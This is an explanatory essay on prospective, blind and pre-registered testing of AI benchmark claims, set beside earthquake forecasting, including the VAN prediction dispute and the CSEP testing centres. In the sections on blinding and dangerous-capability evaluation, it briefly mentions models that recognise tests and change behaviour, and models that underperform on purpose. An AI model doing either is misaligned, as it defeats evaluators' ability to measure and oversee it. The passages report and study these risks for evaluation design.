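# Prospective blind testing of claimed AI capabilities, and the example of earthquake forecasting

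## What makes a test prospective, blind or pre-registered

In a prospective test, the testers fix the method, the data source and the scoring before the outcomes exist. In a blind test, they hide the answers, or the identity of whatever they are judging, from people or systems that this knowledge could influence. Many researchers also pre-register their tests, which means publishing a dated record of the hypothesis, method and analysis before anyone can see the results. Medical researchers have long relied on these practices. Seismologists built permanent testing centres around them. These centres are independent of the competitors, and they hold the submitted forecasting models, run them and score them by fixed rules. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, mostly support their claims in other ways.

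### From benchmark to announcement

Their usual evidence is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Software often does the marking, and NAAIMES (2026) calls such tests "automated evaluations" in a best-practice document that Singapore's AI safety institute hosts. On release day the company publishes its scores beside those of its rivals.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, contains about forty rows of such scores. In one row, Astra scores 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, compared with 83.0% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these models itself and noted that the ordinary ChatGPT product might give slightly different output. It reported each score as the maximum "at any effort", meaning the best result across settings for how much computing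 the model uses on a task. Several of the benchmarks are internal to the company, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe the standard form of such a claim as just a model, a benchmark name and a score. To see how much that form leaves out, they gathered about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting that a second team would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time, which suggests that a second report would often have disagreed with the first where only one exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected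 comments on a draft guide to the subject in early 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Contamination, cherry-picking and hindsight adjustment

Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to the test questions or their answers during training or testing. For example, a developer might include in the training text a web page with 60 of an exam's 100 questions and their answers. If the model reproduces those 60 answers and gets 20 of the other 40 questions right, it scores 80%, although its accuracy on questions that were not in its training text is only 50%.

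This can happen without anyone cheating. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) attributes it to scale, since developers train on nearly all the text they can get, which almost inevitably includes benchmark questions. It is harder to prove that a particular model was trained on a benchmark, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close. The researchers took four public base models, which have been through only the first, text-predicting stage of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with the test's next questions in order, word for word, including a typing error in the original. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, along with the reference solutions,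 while the comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9%.

The researchers then recomputed the averages over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The lower figure probably understates ERNIE's ability, since it might have solved some of the leaked problems unaided. But the method detects only verbatim recitation, so a model that recites nothing may still have been trained on the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also distinguishes contamination from tuning towards a benchmark, where developers train on similar questions without using the real ones. A sealed test set, whose questions or answers the testers keep from developers until testing is over, prevents contamination but still allows such tuning.

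Cherry-picking means running several attempts, models or analyses and reporting only the favourable ones. A start-up might try ten versions of a share-picking program for a month and show investors only the one that made money. Something similar happens in public chatbot rankings, where some large providers have been able to test multiple variants of their models, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

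The size of the problem is easy to work out. Take a useless method that has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, the conventional tolerance for false positives in much of science. It fails a single test with probability 0.95, and it fails 20 independent tests in a row with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 0.36. The chance of at least one spurious success is therefore

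1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. Fourteen looks are already enough to make a false success more likely than not. Looks that overlap, such as 20 analyses of the same data, usually give a lower figure. A reader who knows the number of looks can correct for it: a tolerance of 0.25% on each of the 20 tests brings the overall risk back to about 5%. A reader who sees only the winning result has nothing to correct with.

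Reporting the maximum over several settings is similar to this but milder, and it is openly declared. If five effort settings were equally good, and each measured score had an independent random error of about two points, the best of the five scores would on average be 2.3 points too high. That error hardly matters when two models are 15 points apart, but it matters a good deal when they are one or two points apart, as they are in several rows of OpenAI's tables.

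Hindsight adjustment means changing what counts as success after learning the outcome. Suppose a developer announces that its model will find a serious flaw in a major web browser by June. By June the model has found a moderate flaw in a little-used browser extension, and the developer declares the forecast correct on the grounds that extensions run inside browsers. The developer has reported the facts accurately but changed the meaning of "serious" and "browser". Earthquake researchers have had trouble with this for decades and now try to prevent it. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018), in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, require modellers to specify a forecast "with zero degrees of freedom". The observations come from a source that everyone agreed on beforehand, and neither modellers nor testers may reinterpret them afterwards.

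### Testing on the past and on the future

The same researchers classify tests by when the data originated and who could have known them. For example, a seismologist in 2026 might have a new method for forecasting earthquakes in Italy and a catalogue of earthquakes recorded from 2000 to 2025.

If she scores her method on that catalogue, the test is retrospective, because the data already existed when she built the method and she could have known them. As a rule of thumb, seismologists treat a retrospective result as an upper bound on how well the method will do in future.

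She can instead run a pseudo-prospective test, which is stricter. She splits the past data by date, fits the method on 2000 to 2015 and scores it on 2016 to 2025. The fitting does not use the later data, but she knows that damaging earthquakes struck central Italy in 2016, and she may have drawn her map or chosen her settings accordingly. As Schorlemmer and colleagues point out, this can happen unconsciously, and it affects both kinds of test on past data.

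In a prospective test, a forecaster hands over the method and the scoring rules now and waits for the earthquakes of 2027. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*, call this the gold standard. They also accept a delayed version, in which the forecast is run later but the model has no access to data from after the forecast date. Prospective testing takes time, so *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) treats pseudo-prospective runs as a preparation or complement where full prospective testing is not yet feasible.

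AI developers also split test data by date. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen old flaws in training. So the company built a second set from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, still ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination of the original set may explain the drops, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. In the seismologists' terms, the test was pseudo-prospective at best, because the flaws were already on record when OpenAI assembled it. Even that label applies only if Astra's training data stop before June.

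### Three separate properties

A test can be prospective, blind or pre-registered without being either of the other two, although people often confuse these properties. Three invented cases show each property on its own.

Suppose a company freezes a forecasting model on 1 January, agrees internally on a scoring rule, and has the model forecast the spring's elections and commodity prices. The test is prospective, and the answers cannot have leaked into training because the events had not happened yet. But the company has not pre-registered the test by publishing a plan, so outsiders may never hear of poor results. The test is also not blind, because the employees who settle doubtful cases know which forecasts came from their own model.

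A test can be blind without being prospective or pre-registered. Suppose a university gives a model and a group of students thirty-year-old exam papers that have never left a filing cabinet, and a clerk removes the names before the examiners mark the scripts. This is a fairly good blind test, but it is not prospective, because the correct answers are decades old. It is not pre-registered either, because the university lodged no plan and is therefore free to try six models and publish only the best result.

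Suppose a research group posts a dated plan that names one model, commits to running it once on a benchmark, and specifies the analysis. Anyone can check that the group followed the plan. But if the benchmark has been on the public web for years, the model may have memorised every answer.

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, want AI evaluators to pre-register their plans by depositing them in a time-stamped repository, and to explain any later departure from them. When a plan has to stay secret because it contains the test questions, testers can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the document that lets anyone check later that nobody changed it. The code proves that the document existed on that date, but not that it was the only one. Somebody could still cherry-pick by committing to 20 different forecasts and revealing only the correct one, so readers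 need a list of every commitment the person made.

### Who can be blind, and to what

Calling a test "blind" tells a reader little unless it is clear who is blinded. In a test of an AI model, at least four parties could be blinded.

- The developer can be blind to the questions and answers. NIST (2026) set up a programme in July 2026 in which developers volunteer their models for testing on blind data in a closed environment, so as to reduce the risk of contamination. The closed environment matters: if testers instead send their questions to the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to keep a copy.
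- The model can be blind to the answers and also to the fact that it is being tested. The second is hard to arrange. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Evaluation awareness is the name for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.
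- The grader can be blind to which system produced an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that its scientists preferred the model's hypotheses in molecular biology about 80% of the time in blinded comparisons with its older Opus-class models. Removing the label does not remove the style, though, and people who work with these models every day may recognise one from a paragraph.
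- The question writer can be blind to how particular models perform. A writer who tries out draft questions on one model and keeps those it fails has built a test that is unfair to that model and flattering to its rivals.

### Reference models, elicitation and tests for danger

Even a clean score must be compared with that of a reference model, or baseline, a simple method that a new one must beat to be credited with skill. In a district where a strong earthquake strikes on one day in 200, a forecaster who says "no earthquake" every morning is right 99.5% of the time but has no skill. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a simple method matched a complex one. DeVries and colleagues published in *Nature* a neural network with 13,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, that forecast where aftershocks would occur, and Mignan and Broccardo then matched its results with a formula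 that had only two. Mignan and Broccardo also reviewed 77 papers on neural networks and earthquake prediction, and found that only 47% included any baseline. For a language model, the baseline might be last year's model, a person with a search engine, or random guessing, which scores 25% on four-option questions.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, further training and computing effort that testers use to get the best performance from a model. Two honest teams testing the same model on the same questions can report quite different scores because one of them tried harder at this. NAAIMES therefore includes elicitation experiments in the design of an evaluation. If a pre-registered plan doesn't specify elicitation, choices that testers make later can still determine much of the result.

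This matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through biology or cyber-attack. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could do harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to perform them. If it succeeds, the developer restricts the model or holds back its release. Some of these studies measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on such risks.

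Unlike in a product launch, a developer that wants to release a model gains from a low score on these tests, and half-hearted elicitation will produce one. Barnett and Thiergart call it a false negative when evaluators wrongly conclude that a model cannot do something. They think evaluators may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation when testing for human misuse, provided they get fuller access to the model than any attacker would have. They are more pessimistic about harm that a model might do on its own initiative. Evaluators would have to come close to the true limit of the model's abilities, even though it might underperform on purpose, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way for evaluators to show that they had done so.

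## Earthquake predictions that could not be settled: the VAN dispute

In 1981 three physicists at the University of Athens, Panayiotis Varotsos, K. Alexopoulos and K. Nomicos, announced that electrical signals in the ground came before earthquakes in Greece. The VAN group, named after their initials, issued dozens of predictions by telegram and claimed to have foreseen most of the country's large earthquakes. Other researchers examined the same predictions and earthquake lists and attributed the successes to luck. The dispute continued into the late 1990s, mainly because the two sides had never agreed beforehand on what would count as a success.

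### The method and the claim

VAN's stations recorded voltages between pairs of electrodes in the ground, some 50 to 100 metres apart and others several kilometres apart. The group compared readings from the closer pairs with those from the farther pairs to rule out interference from nearby factories and transmitters, and called what remained seismic electric signals. It used a signal to estimate the coming earthquake's magnitude, rough time and epicentre (the point on the surface above where the rupture starts). It then sent a prediction to the Greek authorities and scientists abroad.

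In January 1998 the magazine *Physics Today* reported that Varotsos had predicted, weeks ahead, most major Greek earthquakes of recent years. That June it printed an exchange of letters, *Claims of Success in Using Geoelectrical Precursors to Predict Earthquakes Are Criticized*, in which Stavrakakis, who directed the institute that monitors earthquakes in Greece, called the statement "completely wrong". Robert Geller of Tokyo University and four colleagues sent a longer criticism, and Varotsos and two colleagues replied.

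In that reply, the VAN group said it had predicted 10 of the 14 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in Greece between 1987 and 1995. It gave its tolerances as 0.7 units of magnitude, about 100 km and up to several weeks. Its best evidence came from the two largest earthquakes of the period, in May and June 1995. James Lighthill, who had chaired a review meeting on VAN at the Royal Society in London, confirmed that he had received the corresponding predictions on 2 and 20 May, 11 and 26 days before the earthquakes.

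### What a prediction has to state

A prediction has to give a place, a time and a magnitude, with limits clear enough that anyone can tell afterwards whether an earthquake falls inside them. *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction* (Jackson, 1996) gives an example for California that covers earthquakes of magnitude 6.0 or more during 1996, less than 20 km deep, inside a stated rectangle of latitude and longitude. The example also specifies the catalogues to use for magnitude and location, the date for consulting them and the time zone. Naming the catalogues matters because they disagree. Even VAN noted that reported magnitudes for the same earthquake often differ by 0.3 to 0.4 units.

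Jackson's example is easy to score, but a success would prove little. About 1.5 earthquakes a year fit the description, and if they strike at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.78.

A forecaster with no method at all would be right nearly four times in five.

Loose tolerances have the same effect. *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors* (Mulargia and Gasperini, 1992) found that VAN's own account of its 1987 to 1989 predictions used more than one set of tolerances. The paper scored 29 predictions under each set, allowing a magnitude error of up to 0.7 units.

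| Distance allowed | Time allowed | Correct predictions out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 11 days | 1 |
| 30 km | 22 days | 4 |
| 120 km | 11 days | 20 |
| 120 km | 22 days | 28 |

The loosest limits cover 32 times as much space and time as the tightest, because a circle four times as wide has 16 times the area and the period is twice as long. According to Mulargia and Gasperini's calculation, chance could explain the results in every row.

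Alarm periods with no clear end cause a further problem. Suppose a group sends a telegram on 1 March predicting an earthquake of magnitude 5.5, give or take 0.7. An earthquake of magnitude 4.9 strikes the area on 6 March, and one of magnitude 6.1 follows on 28 March. If the first event closes the alarm, the group has predicted something unremarkable. If the alarm stays open, the group can claim to have predicted the damaging earthquake. Geller and colleagues accused VAN of doing this routinely, and said that small events fitting its vague announcements occurred somewhere in Greece every few days. VAN replied that by this reasoning a correct prediction of a magnitude 7 earthquake would fail if a few small shocks came first. Either rule could be defended, but it has to be chosen before the earthquakes happen, so Jackson advised forecasters to state in advance what would end a prediction.

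A second paper, Jackson's *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method* (1996), lists what evaluators need before they can judge any method that switches an alarm on and off. They need numerical descriptions of the observations that trigger an alarm and of the earthquakes it predicts. They also need records of all previous alarms and complete lists of the earthquakes the method predicted and those it missed. Jackson concluded that VAN had not adequately provided either description, so its method was not yet ready for evaluation. VAN's stated lead time had also changed. According to Geller and colleagues, it was a few minutes or about seven hours in 1981, 6 to 115 hours in 1984, and a month or two by the 1990s.

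### Ten out of fourteen

A score of 10 out of 14 is less impressive given the number of predictions it took. Geller and colleagues counted 63 announcements over the eight and a half years, many of which named alternative earthquakes, bringing the total to 94. If each announcement stayed open for two months, the 63 placed end to end would cover ten and a half years, longer than the whole period. Stavros Anagnostopoulos, a Greek scientist who had officially reviewed some of the predictions, added in the same exchange that Greece has a magnitude 5.5 earthquake about every two months.

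VAN objected that this arithmetic left out geography. A circle of radius 100 km covers only about a thirtieth of a square 1,000 km on each side, so a guesser would need about 30 simultaneous predictions to be sure of covering the next earthquake. The correction is fair, but it overstates the number needed because earthquakes are not evenly spread. A guesser who knows which parts of Greece are active needs far fewer predictions.

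Geller also rescored the ten claimed successes with a time limit of one month, and reported that nearly all broke at least one of the limits on distance, time or magnitude. VAN maintained that all ten were within its tolerances. Each side could defend its own count because there was no published time limit that both accepted.

### Two verdicts on the same predictions

Statisticians could at least test whether the predictions had more hits than chance would produce. Such a test requires a null hypothesis, a precise description of what would happen by chance. Two analyses of the 1987 to 1989 predictions used different null hypotheses.

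Richard Aceves, Stephen Park and David Strauss compared VAN with random predictions drawn from a map of 25 years of Greek earthquakes, so that active areas came up more often. Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply to “Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method”*, quote their results with approval. With a limit of 5 days between prediction and earthquake, VAN's hit rate was 35.7%, which the random predictions matched less than 0.06% of the time. With a limit of 22 days, its hit rate was 67.9%, which they matched less than 0.07% of the time.

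Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, scored 28 of the predictions by rules that VAN had by then proposed, counting only earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. He found seven successes, which came from five of the predictions. To estimate how many successes would occur by chance, he shuffled the dates of the earthquakes in the Greek catalogue a million times, keeping their places and magnitudes fixed. The shuffled catalogues gave 3.26 successes on average, and seven or more in 3.6% of cases, which passes the usual 5% test. But with a US catalogue of the same region, VAN had six successes, and chance produced at least that many about 10 to 12% of the time.

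Kagan then tried a rule that used no electrical measurements. Aftershocks nearly always follow a large earthquake, and sometimes a larger earthquake does too, so he declared an alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. The stronger the earthquake, the larger the area the alarm covered and the longer it lasted. After a magnitude 5.5 earthquake, for example, it covered a radius of about 46 km for 33 days. This rule also had seven successes. By chance it would have had only 2.2 on average, and seven or more in 0.4% of cases, so by this measure it did better than VAN.

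The comparison is imperfect. The rule raised 46 alarms, against 28 for VAN (43 if alternatives are counted separately), and Kagan chose its two adjustable settings after some experimenting on the same data. But by his count, VAN's rules had at least six such settings, and VAN had adjusted them knowing the outcomes.

His list of successes shows how clustering could help a predictor. On 30 May 1988 VAN predicted an earthquake in western Greece, and two of magnitude 5.0 followed in early June. But anyone expecting aftershocks could have made the same prediction, because earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 and 5.5 had struck within about 15 km of the same place on 18 and 22 May.

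### Why the null hypothesis decides the verdict

Aceves, Park and Strauss can therefore be right that VAN beat their random predictor, and Kagan can be right that VAN did no better than a rule of thumb. The random predictor in the first study took into account where earthquakes tend to happen, but not when the last one occurred. A method that follows recent earthquakes, deliberately or not, will easily beat that predictor but will have no advantage over a rule based on the same recent earthquakes.

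Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, compare this with weather forecasting. The rule "if it rains today, predict rain tomorrow" works fairly well because wet days come in runs, and a meteorologist who can't improve on it has little to offer. They built a deliberately naive earthquake predictor to show how easily such a rule passes a standard test. After any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more anywhere in the world, it predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. The rule correctly predicted 85 of the 2,013 such earthquakes from 2000 to 2004, even though Luen and Stark gave it no credit for an earthquake that followed a larger one nearby. When they shuffled the dates of the earthquakes 1,000 times, the rule never predicted more than 48. The usual test would therefore count its success as statistically significant (P < 0.001), although the rule contains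 no new knowledge about earthquakes.

The fault lies in the shuffling, which Kagan's first test also used. Shuffling breaks up the clusters of earthquakes but leaves the predictions unchanged, whereas someone following the rule would have issued different predictions if the earthquakes had come on other dates. Luen and Stark prefer to keep the earthquakes as they happened and compare a method's score with that of a simple automatic rule, which serves as a reference model in the sense of the previous section. They think this is a better comparison than an imaginary Earth on which earthquakes occur independently.

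Some researchers first try to remove the clusters from the catalogue, which they call declustering, but this did not settle the VAN case. Aceves, Park and Strauss found VAN still formally significant after declustering, according to Varotsos and Lazaridou. Kagan tried two versions of one declustering method. Chance would have done as well as VAN 3.3% of the time under the milder version and 35% of the time under the stricter one, which removed four of the seven successes.

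None of this proves that the electrical signals were worthless. Kagan allowed that a real link might exist, though he thought it would be weak and hard to establish. His rule provides a rival explanation. To exclude it, VAN would have to show that clustering and electrical signals together predict earthquakes better than clustering alone.

### VAN's defence, and a later set of predictions

The group denied that it had fitted its tolerances to the results. Varotsos, Lazaridou and Hadjicontis (1996), in *Reply to “Earthquake prediction evaluation standards applied to the VAN Method”*, said that they had published the limits for most predictions before 1987, and had set the time limit in 1988 for only three out of 29. Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996) conceded to another critic, in *Reply to “A few considerations for ascribing statistical significance to earthquake predictions”*, that they had extended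 the time limit after the event in two of 25 successes. Both involved a series of signals instead of a single one, which they said they had recognised as a new kind of case well in advance.

If the dates are as VAN gives them, the charge of wholesale hindsight adjustment is too strong. But two of the seven successes on Kagan's list count only because VAN allows 22 days for a series of signals, rather than the 11 days it allows for a single signal, and two cases matter when there are so few successes. In those two cases, the earthquakes came 16.5 and 21.5 days after the predictions.

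Even if a method's rules are doubtful, they can be tested unchanged on new data. Mulargia and Gasperini (1996), in *VAN*, applied the latest version of VAN's rules to the predictions of 1990 to 1992, changing only the region, because the group had by then closed some stations. They found no significant association with later earthquakes. This is better evidence than any further analysis of 1987 to 1989, although critics of the method scored the predictions after the fact.

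They also found that VAN's newer predictions tended to follow earthquakes. They had noticed the same tendency in the earlier data, but the evidence there was weak, with only two of some 80 combinations of limits significant at the 5% level. Geller and colleagues suspected that VAN was taking cues from recent earthquakes, perhaps unconsciously. VAN replied that the critics' statistics would make even a perfect precursor look like an after-effect. That can happen where earthquakes cluster, because a correct warning of the second earthquake comes after the first.

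### Forecasts specific enough to fail

Forecasts based on seismic gaps turned out differently. A seismic gap is a stretch of an active fault that has not had a large earthquake for a long time. According to the gap hypothesis, the danger there grows as strain builds up, while a stretch that has just ruptured is safer for a while. In 1979 McCann and colleagues used this idea to sort 125 zones around the Pacific by their earthquake potential. Unlike VAN's telegrams, their map clearly showed which places they considered more dangerous.

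More than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above struck in the next ten years. Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, compared them with the map and rejected the hypothesis with high confidence. Zones with recent earthquakes had been more dangerous than usual and the gaps relatively quiet, so clustering again described the record better.

Stuart Nishenko published a more precise version in 1991. He gave about 100 zones a probability of a "characteristic" earthquake, one of the size he thought typical of that zone, within 5, 10 and 20 years from the start of 1989. Kagan and Jackson (1995), in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, added up the five-year probabilities and got 9.2 expected earthquakes, but only two occurred. If Nishenko's probabilities were right and such earthquakes strike independently, the chance of two or fewer was about 0.5%. Kagan and Jackson traced part of the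 overestimate to the choice of zones. Nishenko had included some because they had had two or more large earthquakes in earlier centuries, which made such earthquakes look more frequent than they are.

Even this forecast was ambiguous, since Nishenko had not said clearly how far below the characteristic size an earthquake could fall and still count. Kagan and Jackson therefore tried several thresholds. A lower one brought the number of earthquakes closer to the forecast, but the forecast failed at least one of their tests at every threshold. These were early versions of the tests that testing centres later adopted. Kagan and Jackson could reject the forecast despite the ambiguity because its zones, dates and probabilities were fixed.

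Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, repeated the test when one forecast was more than 20 years old and the other more than 10, and both failed again. The testers still had to use some judgement in scoring, because McCann and colleagues had given categories without probabilities. They had to assume, for instance, that a high-risk zone was twice as likely to rupture as a low-risk one.

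Defenders of the gap idea think these tests examined the wrong version of it. Philibosian and Meltzner (2020), in *Segmentation and supercycles*, blame the sceptical results partly on too rigid a use of the characteristic-earthquake model, since real faults sometimes rupture in part and sometimes together with their neighbours. Lay and Nishenko (2022), in *Updated concepts of seismic gaps and asperities to assess great earthquake hazard*, argue that smaller earthquakes and poor historical records weakened the earlier tests. They restrict the idea to magnitude 7.8 and above, because two smaller ruptures can lie side by side without breaking the same piece of fault. Six earthquakes of that size have struck western South America this century, all in places seismologists had already named as gaps, 74 to 261 years after the last very large earthquake there.

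The physical reason for the higher threshold is plausible, and the forecasts deserve some credit for naming the places beforehand. But the six successes are hard to evaluate without knowing how much of the coast was labeled a "gap" at the time, and the new threshold came after the old forecasts had failed. Lay and Nishenko also name four stretches of particular concern now, in northern Ecuador and Colombia, southeastern Peru, north Chile and north-central Chile, where they expect elevated hazard "within the coming decades". To score that as a forecast, someone would first have to set an end date and calculate how often earthquakes of this size would strike those stretches by chance.

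## How earthquake forecasts came to be tested in advance

Jackson's 1996 papers explained what a testable earthquake prediction has to contain. Ten years later, seismologists still had no reliable way to collect such predictions and score them. Jordan (2006) gave four reasons in *Earthquake Predictability, Brick by Brick*. Journal articles seldom contained enough detail for outsiders to evaluate a method. Researchers kept adjusting their methods, so the predictions became "moving targets". Individual groups usually lacked the money, expertise or incentive to run a test lasting years. Forecasters often specified the data for judging a prediction so loosely that people disagreed about whether it had come true, as they did with VAN.

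The US Geological Survey and the Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC), a research consortium, supported a working group called Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM), which organised a five-year forecasting contest in California. Thomas Jordan, who directed SCEC, then proposed a permanent, worldwide successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). CSEP took over the Californian contest and set up testing centres in other countries.

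### One question for every forecaster

According to Bray and Schoenberg (2013), RELM's organisers encouraged participants to submit differing models rather than agree on a single best one, in the hope that competition would be more useful than consensus. Some groups smoothed the locations of past earthquakes into a map of future risk. Others based their forecasts on the slow deformation of the ground or the rate at which known faults slip. To make the results comparable, every group had to answer the same question in the same format, as Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues (2010) describe in *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment*.

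The test region was California plus a margin of about one degree, so that it included any earthquake that might shake the state. The organisers divided it into 7,682 cells, each measuring 0.1 degrees of latitude by 0.1 degrees of longitude, or roughly 11 km by 9 km. Within each cell they sorted earthquakes into magnitude bins, in steps of 0.1 from 4.95 to 8.95, with one more bin for anything larger. This gave 41 bins per cell and about 315,000 in all.

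For each bin, forecasters gave the number of earthquakes they expected over the five years. This was usually tiny, such as 0.0001, because most cells have no earthquake of that size in five years. Forecasters whose data did not cover the whole region could mark the cells where their forecast should not count.

The aftershocks of one large earthquake could dominate the count for the whole five years, and some models forecast only independent earthquakes, or mainshocks. The organisers therefore ran two contests, one for all earthquakes and one for mainshocks, which they identified with a fixed declustering procedure.

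The organisers received 17 forecasts before the deadline of 1 January 2006. John Ebel's group then found errors in parts of its two forecasts and submitted corrected versions on 12 November 2006. The organisers accepted them but scored them only on earthquakes after that date, in a new group with all the original forecasts. The faulty versions stayed in the first group. Two target earthquakes had already struck that year, so the corrected versions were not scored on them.

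Everyone also agreed in advance to score the forecasts against the earthquake catalogue of the Advanced National Seismic System, using the magnitudes listed there regardless of which magnitude scale the network had used. Because measured locations and magnitudes are never exact, the testers also made 1,000 copies of the catalogue with random errors of realistic size added, to see how much measurement error affected the results.

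CSEP's organisers set a standard of "zero degrees of freedom" for forecasts, which requires this much detail, and even then people can misread the rules. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (Werner, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) tested twelve forecasts from a similar contest in Italy against past earthquakes. Six predicted too many earthquakes because the forecasters had calibrated them on one magnitude scale, while the contest used another on which the same earthquake usually has a lower number. Without this trial run, a reader of the final results might have blamed the forecasters' theories about earthquakes.

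### Handing over the model

A modeller can submit a five-year forecast as a table of numbers and wait for the results, but a model that makes daily forecasts has to be rerun each day with data on the latest earthquakes. If modellers ran these models themselves, they could change a setting after a bad week, and nobody else would know which version had made which forecast. The rules described in *RELM Testing Center* (Schorlemmer and Gerstenberger, 2007) therefore required modellers to install their one-day and one-year models, with the source code, at the testing centre.

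From then on the centre ran the model without its author. Schorlemmer (2007), in *Release of CSEP Testing Center Software*, lists the steps the software carried out on a schedule: generating the forecasts, downloading and preparing the earthquake catalogue, comparing the two, and storing and reporting the results. The centre recorded each model's submission date and tested the model only on later periods. An author with a better idea could submit a new model, but its testing started from its own submission date.

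The centre also kept every data file and a record of the computer set-up for each test, so that anyone could repeat the calculation later. Its software, the five-year forecasts and most of the installed models were public. Although competitors could copy a published forecast, secrecy was unnecessary because the earthquakes that would be used to score the forecasts had not happened yet.

Some forecasts, such as those that government agencies issue from their own computers, don't fit this arrangement. In their 2018 review of CSEP, Schorlemmer and colleagues hoped to test such forecasts using automatic transfers and a record of every change to the underlying model. They accepted that forecasts without full documentation could still be biased in ways a tester would not see.

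### Testing a forecast against what happened

*Earthquake likelihood model testing* (Schorlemmer, Gerstenberger and colleagues, 2007) describes the two kinds of test the organisers planned. A consistency test checks whether the observed earthquakes are plausible if the forecast is right. A comparative test checks which of two forecasts did better.

The number test is the simplest consistency test. It looks only at the total for the whole region. RELM's participants agreed to treat each expected number as the mean of a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If a forecast expects λ earthquakes, the probability of exactly n is

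P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

Suppose a forecast expects 20 earthquakes and 31 occur. (California did in fact have 31 target earthquakes during the contest, according to Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*.) Adding up the formula for 31, 32, 33 and so on, with λ = 20, gives

P(31 or more) ≈ 0.013.

A forecast can be wrong in either direction, so the group split its 5% tolerance into 2.5% for too many earthquakes and 2.5% for too few. A probability of 1.3% is below the 2.5% limit, so the forecast fails. It would have passed with any total from 12 to 29 earthquakes.

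The number test ignores location. A forecaster who put all 20 earthquakes in the wrong corner of the state could still pass, so CSEP also uses a spatial test. The testers add up the forecasts for all magnitude bins in each cell, then rescale the map so that its total equals the number of earthquakes that occurred, which removes any error in the overall number. They score the map by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the observed pattern, so an earthquake in a cell with a low forecast lowers the score sharply.

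To judge whether the score is too low, testers need to know what scores would be normal if the map were right. A computer scatters as many imaginary earthquakes over the map as really occurred, placing more in the cells where the forecast is higher, and scores the result. Bayona, Savran and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for each forecast in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (2022). A forecast fails if the real earthquakes score below about 95% of the imaginary sets, because too many of them struck in places that the forecaster thought unlikely. An unusually high score does not count against it.

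Logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes overconfident forecasts. Two of the forecasts that Werner and colleagues tried out in Italy gave about half the country's cells only 0.00000001 expected earthquakes each. An even spread over the whole map would have given every cell about 0.001, or 100,000 times as many. A magnitude 5.4 earthquake struck in one of the low-rate cells, off the north coast of Sicily, and both forecasts failed. To offset one such miss and match the even spread's score, a forecast would need about eleven earthquakes in cells where it expected three times the even rate.

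A forecast of exactly zero scores even worse if an earthquake occurs. Italy's reference model for seismic hazard gave zero probability to any earthquake above magnitude 6.25 in the part of western Sicily where one of magnitude 6.39 had killed several hundred people in 1968. When Werner and colleagues tested the model on the decade that included the 1968 earthquake, it scored minus infinity.

### Measuring one forecast against another

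Passing the consistency tests shows little, because a vague forecast can pass them. Halfway through RELM, the uncorrected mainshock forecast from Ebel's group had passed both consistency tests then in use, but it lost all six comparisons with other forecasts that had passed. Comparing forecasts also requires less agreement about the truth. The organisers had no null hypothesis that everyone accepted, so they compared every forecast with every other.

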